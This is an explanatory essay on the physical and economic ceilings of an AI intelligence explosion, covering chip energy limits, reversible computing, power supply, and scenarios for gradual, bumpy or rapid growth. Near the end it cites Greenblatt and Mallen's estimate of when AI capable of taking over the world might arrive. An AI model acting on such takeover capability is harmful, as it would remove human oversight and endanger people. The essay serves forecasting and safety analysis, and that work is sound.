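DaemonicSigil objects that a computer doesn't have to multiply the way a brain's synapses do, and calculates that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog one. Cannell called this nonsense because it ignores how real multipliers work. A conventional multiplier with 1,200 switches at 1 eV each, and ten tiles of wire per switch as Cannell assumes, would use about 13,000 eV, so his figure is reasonable for a conventional design. Nobody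 knows how to build a machine that achieves either 0.32 eV per multiplication or 10 erasures per operation.

Cannell agreed that he should have written about limits on "conventional computation" rather than on all computation. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view but became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

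The critics seem right about the physics, but their views on near-term chips are fairly similar to Cannell's. His 1–2 OOMs of room is close to the 2.3 that Ho and colleagues found by another method, and Byrnes doesn't predict that anyone will overcome the voltage problem. The two sides disagree mainly about what future inventors could do. Cannell was arguing against a sudden explosion on ordinary hardware, so he was right to use the limits of conventional chips. Those limits are a much weaker guide to a longer explosion in which AI does decades' worth of chip research.

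Other readers of *Brain Efficiency* questioned whether energy matters so much. One compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently but are outperformed by planes that burn cheap fuel. Cannell himself estimated that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model at about a kilowatt each, if people knew the brain's algorithms. Each copy would use 100 times the brain's power, but he also noted that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. So even if Cannell is right about hardware, AI could become much cheaper than human labour, and better software could still make it far more capable.

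### How reversible computing avoids the limit

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes on the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again turns it back to 0.

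A long calculation with reversible gates leaves many intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that the gates saved. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the search for algorithms with more reversible steps to a 1973 paper by Charles Bennett. He proposed running the calculation forwards, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backwards to return the memory to its starting state, so that only the copied answer ever needs erasing.

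The savings could be very large for AI, which spends most of its time multiplying long lists of numbers and adding up the results. With lists of 1,000 numbers, this takes about 2,000 operations and gives one 8-bit answer. A reversible computer could do this with 8 erasures, compared with 20,000 under Davidson and colleagues' conversion. In principle, this raises the ceiling by another 3 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues say that reversible computing could conceivably go beyond their estimate, but they give no figure.

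Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers the energy in its signals. A conventional chip connects a wire abruptly to a fixed voltage, which wastes energy as heat, and later dumps the charge. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that adiabatic circuits raise the supply voltage gradually, so the voltage across any conducting path stays small and little energy turns into heat. The circuit then returns the charge to the supply, where a resonator can store the recovered energy until the next cycle.

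### Speed and circuit overhead

The slower the voltage changes, the less energy the circuit loses. *RENESIS* estimates that energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation runs about ten times slower. A company would need about ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

Running chips more slowly to save energy would cost far more than it saves at current prices. If H100s ran ten times slower, matching what one now does in five years would take $300,000 worth of chips instead of $30,000, while the electricity bill would fall only from $3,000 to $300. Even if chips cost a hundredth as much, the cheapest option would be to run them about three times slower, which would make them about three times as energy efficient. Reversible computing therefore makes sense mainly when electricity is very scarce or chips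 are very cheap. If an intelligence explosion runs short of chips before it runs short of power, most of the extra FLOP/J would be useless.

Reversible circuits are also larger. They need extra wires for working bits, produce unwanted outputs, and spend time undoing intermediate results. *RENESIS* is a design tool that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and checks whether the energy saved is worth the overhead. It finds that reversible logic is best suited to highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. AI training fits that description well, so it might be one of the first good uses.

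### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at MIT built working reversible chips in the late 1990s, according to Fortune (2025), but there was little demand for them. The most advanced recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire, where Frank works. eeNews Europe reports that Vaire made it with a 22-nanometre process, well behind the leading edge, and put most of its effort into the resonator. The logic consists of simple, unoptimised circuits such as adders.

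In August 2025, Vaire's Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That's a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, or 0.15 OOMs. Recovering energy on a chip made in an ordinary factory is a real achievement, but TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* doubts that it will persuade the operators of large data centres. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described Vaire's work as a promising component that needed further demonstrations.

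Proposed designs would do much better. The circuit in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) would recycle about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, which would improve energy efficiency by about 1.5 OOMs if everything else stayed the same. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times (3.6 OOMs) as efficient as irreversible ones. It also says Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

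Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Even if this very optimistic forecast came true, the change would come too late for an intelligence explosion that lasts only a year or two, unless AI greatly sped up the research and factories could switch to the new chips just as quickly.

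## How large each kind of explosion could become

Davidson and colleagues add up their ceilings for software, chip technology and chip production to estimate how far three kinds of intelligence explosion could go. A software explosion improves only software, and an AI-technology explosion also improves chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build more chips and the power supply to run them.

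| Explosion | Sum of ceilings | Total | Total in the February 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 OOMs | 13 OOMs |
| AI-technology | 12 + 6 | 18 OOMs | 19 OOMs |
| Full-stack, with energy captured on Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 OOMs | 24 OOMs |
| Full-stack, with all the sun's energy | 12 + 6 + 5 + 9 | 32 OOMs | 33 OOMs |

In the February version, software could become 4–12 OOMs more efficient than the brain. The March version lowered the upper limit to 10. Both versions add 5 OOMs for the gap between AI and the brain, so the midpoint for software fell from 13 OOMs to 12. Every other total includes the software figure, so each of those also fell by one OOM. Forethought's longer essay on the three feedback loops still uses 13.

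### Room for more chips

The 5 OOMs for chip production are an estimate of how much more energy AI chips could use. When Davidson and colleagues wrote their note, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and 10–20% of that went to AI, so AI chips used 0.1–0.3%. Davidson and colleagues think this share could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could capture 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Multiplying the two increases gives a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 OOMs, which they round down to 5. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another factor of a billion, or 9 more OOMs.

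AI has already used up part of the first step. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of global electricity. Its newer report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh and finds that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than the year before. The research firm Gartner forecasts that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, with AI servers using 31% of it. That share is about 175 TWh, or roughly 0.6% of the world's electricity.

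Going from 0.6% to 10–30% would take a 17-fold to 50-fold rise instead of a 100-fold one, which leaves 0.3–0.8 fewer OOMs of growth. The current share may be higher than 0.6%, because Gartner counts cooling separately. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Over a full year, that is about 260 TWh, or 0.9% of the world's electricity.

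The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which would use up another 0.5 OOMs. Growth could be faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If AI's total electricity use grew that fast, it would reach 10–30% of today's supply in three to five years. After that, AI could get much more power only if the world produced much more electricity.

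The 3,000-fold step is far more demanding. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, gives the sunlight that reaches Earth as about 5.5 × 10^24 J a year. That is 11,000 times the primary energy the world used in 2021, so a 3,000-fold rise would require capturing 27% of the sunlight. Solar panels that were 25% efficient would fall slightly short even if they covered the whole planet, including the oceans. If they covered 1% of it, an area about half the size of the United States, they would supply 27 times today's energy use. Limiting them to that area would lower the ceiling for chip production from 5.5 OOMs to 3.4.

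The estimate is too cautious in another respect. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy the world uses, but solar panels would supply all their energy as electricity. AI's 10–30% would then be a share of an electricity supply five times larger, which adds 0.7 OOMs. A ceiling of 4 OOMs would still require an enormous amount of construction, and 5 is close to the physical limit on Earth.

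*The Kelvin Limit* explains that fossil fuels and nuclear fusion add heat that Earth has to radiate into space, whereas most of the sunlight used for solar power would have warmed the planet anyway. By a simple radiation balance, getting 3,000 times today's energy from fusion would warm Earth by about 25°C. Energy beamed down from space would add heat too, so only data centres in space could use the last 9 OOMs.

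### Whether the ceilings add up

The 18 OOMs for an AI-technology explosion are the sum of 12 from software, which is the midpoint of a range, and 6 from chips, which assumes that engineers get close to the Landauer limit. Conventional chips have about 2 OOMs left, so with them the explosion would stop at 14 OOMs.

The totals are also less precise than they look. The next table uses Davidson and Houlden's ranges of 6–16 OOMs for software and 2–6 for chip technology, and keeps chip production at 5 or 14.

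| Explosion | All low ends | Davidson and colleagues | All high ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6 OOMs | 12 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
| AI-technology | 8 OOMs | 18 OOMs | 22 OOMs |
| Full-stack, Earth's energy | 13 OOMs | 23 OOMs | 27 OOMs |
| Full-stack, the sun's energy | 22 OOMs | 32 OOMs | 36 OOMs |

Software and chips are unlikely to both end up at the bottom of their ranges, or both at the top. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two limits are independent, the ceiling on an AI-technology explosion averages 15 OOMs and has a 90% chance of falling between 10 and 20.

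The three ceilings have different starting points. The software ceiling is measured from ASARA, while the chip and energy ceilings are measured from early 2025. Adding the 12 OOMs for software to the 11 for chips and energy on Earth gives a full-stack ceiling of 23 OOMs, which is slightly wrong from either starting point. Suppose ASARA arrives two years after early 2025, and effective compute grows tenfold a year until then, with half of those OOMs coming from software. Software and physical computation would each gain 1 OOM before the explosion begins. The ceiling would then be 24 OOMs above early 2025, because the earlier software progress adds to the 12, but 22 OOMs above ASARA, because 1 of the 11 would already be used. This error is small compared with the ranges, but it grows the longer ASARA takes.

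Some gains might also depend on each other. Forethought points out that more and better chips would allow software improvements that don't work on today's hardware. If so, the software ceiling would rise during an AI-technology explosion, and the sum would be too low. Counting low-precision arithmetic as both a chip gain and a software gain would instead make the sum too high.

The physical part of the total is easier to check. By Ho and colleagues' bound, a year's use of all the world's primary energy could power at most about 10^35 FLOP. Today's AI chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, could perform at most 6 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Physical computation could therefore grow by about 5 OOMs without replacing CMOS or adding to the energy supply, though AI would have to take all the energy that people now use for everything else.

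Davidson and colleagues allow 11 OOMs for chips and energy on Earth, or 12 before rounding. Their unrounded figures imply about 2 × 10^42 FLOP a year, 7 OOMs more than Ho and colleagues' bound. About 5 of the 7 come from chips near the Landauer limit, and the other 2 from the extra solar power. Ho and colleagues think training runs beyond 10^35 FLOP would probably require a radical change, such as adiabatic computing. So nearly half of the 23 OOMs come from chips and energy, and more than half of those depend on technology nobody has built.

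None of the three ceilings includes what a developer could gain by using more of the existing chips. If all 20 million H100-equivalents worked on one training run for three months, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 300 times as much as the largest known run. Companies are unlikely to pool all their chips, but a government might make them pool some, which would be much faster than building new factories.

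### What the OOMs would buy

Forethought converts OOMs into "GPT-sized" jumps. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a thousandfold rise in effective compute, or 3 OOMs. Software could add about four such jumps and chip technology two more. Chip production could add about two using Earth's energy, or about five using all of the sun's. A full-stack explosion could thus bring eight to eleven jumps in total.

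This is hard to picture for AI that starts out as good as the best human researchers. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, is an attempt to make it more concrete. He guesses that once AI has automated AI research, each OOM of software progress buys three things together:

- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more ability, on the scale by which people in the same profession differ

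A millionfold gain is six of these steps, so the number of copies rises 3^6 = 729-fold (roughly 1,000-fold), speed rises 1.25^6 = 3.8-fold (roughly 4-fold), and ability rises by 7.2 SDs. Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies that work 50 times as fast as a person, each about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world. After the millionfold gain, there would be 20 million copies working 200 times as fast as a person, which together could do the work of 4 billion people.

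Each copy would also be about 6 SDs better than the best human, a larger gap than the roughly 5 SDs between the best person and the median in a profession of 2 million people. Greenblatt thinks such systems would have about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as factories that build things atom by atom. His median guess is that the first year after full automation would bring all 6 OOMs, slightly more than the 5.3 in the median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

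He cites several pieces of evidence for roughly 1 SD per OOM. GPT-4 had perhaps 1–1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5 and scored about 1 SD higher on exams designed for people. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 SD better than the one before in programming and mathematics competitions, and o3 used ten times as much computation as o1. The relationship between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2–6 SDs per OOM, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2–4.

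These figures don't agree well. Even among the exams, GPT-4's improvement ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, the American college entrance test, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. The comparison with brains is very indirect, because someone with a larger brain may do better for other reasons, such as being younger or healthier. Greenblatt puts less weight on the brain comparison than on AI's own record, and calls the whole piece more speculative than his usual work.

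He also considers measuring ability by rank, with each OOM improving an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th in its field to 50th. But he thinks this would underestimate progress beyond the human range. He believes the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, although it might be only 3–8 OOMs beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. What 6 OOMs would mean therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale, and there are no people above the human range to test it on.

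### If past scaling doesn't continue

Both translations assume that the next OOM will add as much ability as earlier ones did. The two jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 cover about 6 OOMs, and translating a full-stack explosion this way assumes the same relationship holds for another 23 to 32. If Greenblatt's rates held for the 12 OOMs of a software explosion, AI would have half a million times as many copies, run 15 times as fast and gain 14 SDs of ability. He doesn't extrapolate that far, and his evidence gives no reason to expect the rates to hold.

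Further gains in ability might also become less useful. Greenblatt accepts that in some fields, being 6 SDs better than the best person might hardly improve results. He expects this to be less of a problem in AI research, where the best researchers seem to achieve much more than typical ones. Returns to ability therefore don't appear to fall off near the top of the human range, though they could fall off soon after it.

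OOMs from chips may increase ability less than OOMs from software. Better software can learn more from the same data, but a larger training run usually needs more data. If model size and data grow in proportion, 11 OOMs of extra physical computation would require 5.5 OOMs more data, or about 300,000 times as much. AI could generate some of that data, and companies could use the rest of their new chips to run more copies. The later jumps in a full-stack explosion might then mostly enlarge the AI workforce, which is less useful than making it more capable.

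Even the number of copies is uncertain, because AI may use more computation for each task as it gets better. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, reasoning and work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If more capable AI researchers also think for longer, the number of copies would rise by less than Greenblatt's thousandfold, because some of the computation would go into the longer thinking.

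The number of OOMs is therefore a better guide to how much progress is possible than to what the resulting AI could do. Four GPT-sized jumps beyond the best human researchers would probably be a very large change even if each jump added half as much capability as earlier ones did, but nobody can say with confidence how AI after eleven OOMs of progress would differ from AI after eight.

### Time lags after software

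Once software stops improving quickly, an explosion can continue only as fast as better or more numerous chips arrive. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to matter takes much longer than a three-month training run. NVIDIA's AI revenue had doubled about every 12 months, and from this Forethought estimates that factories need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. A developer could get enough chips for its own largest training runs sooner by taking a bigger share of the supply.

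Upgrading the factories takes longer still, and building new ones takes years. The 5.5 OOMs of growth in chip production would take about 18 years at one doubling a year, or 18 months if AI and robots shortened each doubling to a month.

So far, AI companies have avoided much of this wait. In a post about whether AI could become capable of taking over the world before it greatly expands chip production, Greenblatt and Mallen estimate that AI chips made up about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production. AI companies could therefore multiply their computation by taking capacity away from phones and other products. Using all of that capacity would give them less than 7 times as much computation as when the post appeared, an increase of about 0.8 OOMs. Further growth would require new factories or better chips.

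Other supplies are already short. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. It also reports slow grid connections and a 70% rise in gas turbine orders in 2025. AI could design better chips in the meantime, but it would have to wait for other industries to supply the parts and power.

These lags can shrink. Forethought expects developers to start with the improvements that take the least time, then use the resulting AI to speed up the slower ones, for instance by finding faster ways to build factories. Whether progress also accelerates depends on how strong each loop is. Forethought gives these rough odds, leaving out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles:

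| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the earlier loops |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

The odds are higher for chip technology than for software because doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. Forethought expects fewer when the thinking doubles but the laboratories and machines don't, and as chips approach their limits. The argument for production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. If the robots also improve at all, each doubling takes less time than the last, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

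Forethought's combined estimate of 75% for the software and chip technology loops looks reasonable. If the loops were independent and one strong loop were enough, the combined chance would be 82.5%. A lower figure makes sense if whatever weakens one loop is likely to weaken the other.

A feedback loop can accelerate and still produce only a limited total gain. The efficiency of conventional chips can rise about 200-fold, which is fewer than eight doublings. If chip technology accelerated through all of them, further gains would require a replacement for CMOS. The chip production loop is the slowest to start, but it has the most room to grow with known technology, even if solar panels never cover more than a small part of the planet.

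### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

Forethought combines the lags and the ceilings into three scenarios. In the gradual one, there's no software explosion, so progress speeds up slowly as AI improves chips and then builds more of them, and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy one, a software explosion starts but soon nears its ceiling, and progress slows until the chip loops start to drive it. In the rapid one, software gains 6 OOMs or more within months. The resulting AI then shortens the lags in chip technology and production enough that those loops start before software's slowdown becomes noticeable.

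The strength of the software loop largely decides whether the gradual scenario happens, because without enough feedback there's no software explosion however distant the limit. If an explosion does start, the software ceiling has the most influence on whether it is bumpy or rapid. With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the time needed to gain 6 OOMs depends heavily on how much room there is:

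| Room for software, in years of AI progress | Time to gain 6 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 6 | Decades |
| 11 | About 15 months |
| 16 | About a year |

In the first case, the simulation's conversion gives about 7 OOMs of room, so 6 OOMs are possible in principle. But progress slows so much near the limit that the chip loops would have to take over long before software reached it. A low ceiling therefore leads to the bumpy scenario, while a ceiling in the middle of the range is close to the border between bumpy and rapid. If returns to research fell earlier than assumed in the simulation, even a high ceiling could produce a bumpy path.

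Progress would continue during the slow period of a bumpy explosion. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, which adds an OOM about every two and a half years. Extra chips would also let AI test ideas that previously needed too much compute, so software could start improving again. Even if hardware growth didn't accelerate further, a five-year slow period would add about 2 OOMs of physical compute, plus any software improvements the new chips made possible.

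Greenblatt and Mallen think this wait may not be needed for AI to become dangerous. If AI that clearly outperforms top human experts arrives before 2040, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI capable of taking over will arrive before AI has raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. One commenter objected that hardware and software have always advanced together, and saw no reason for software to pull ahead at this point. Greenblatt replied that AI companies have mostly grown by taking a larger share of existing chip production, which can't continue past 100%. This is a good reason to expect hardware growth to slow, but it doesn't show that software can keep improving without that growth.

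The difference also affects who could intervene. In a rapid explosion, the company or country with the most chips and the best software could pull far ahead before anyone else could react. In a gradual or bumpy one, AI would become far more capable than people only after a long and very visible expansion of industry. ASML, TSMC and the countries they operate in would then have some control over how fast the explosion went.
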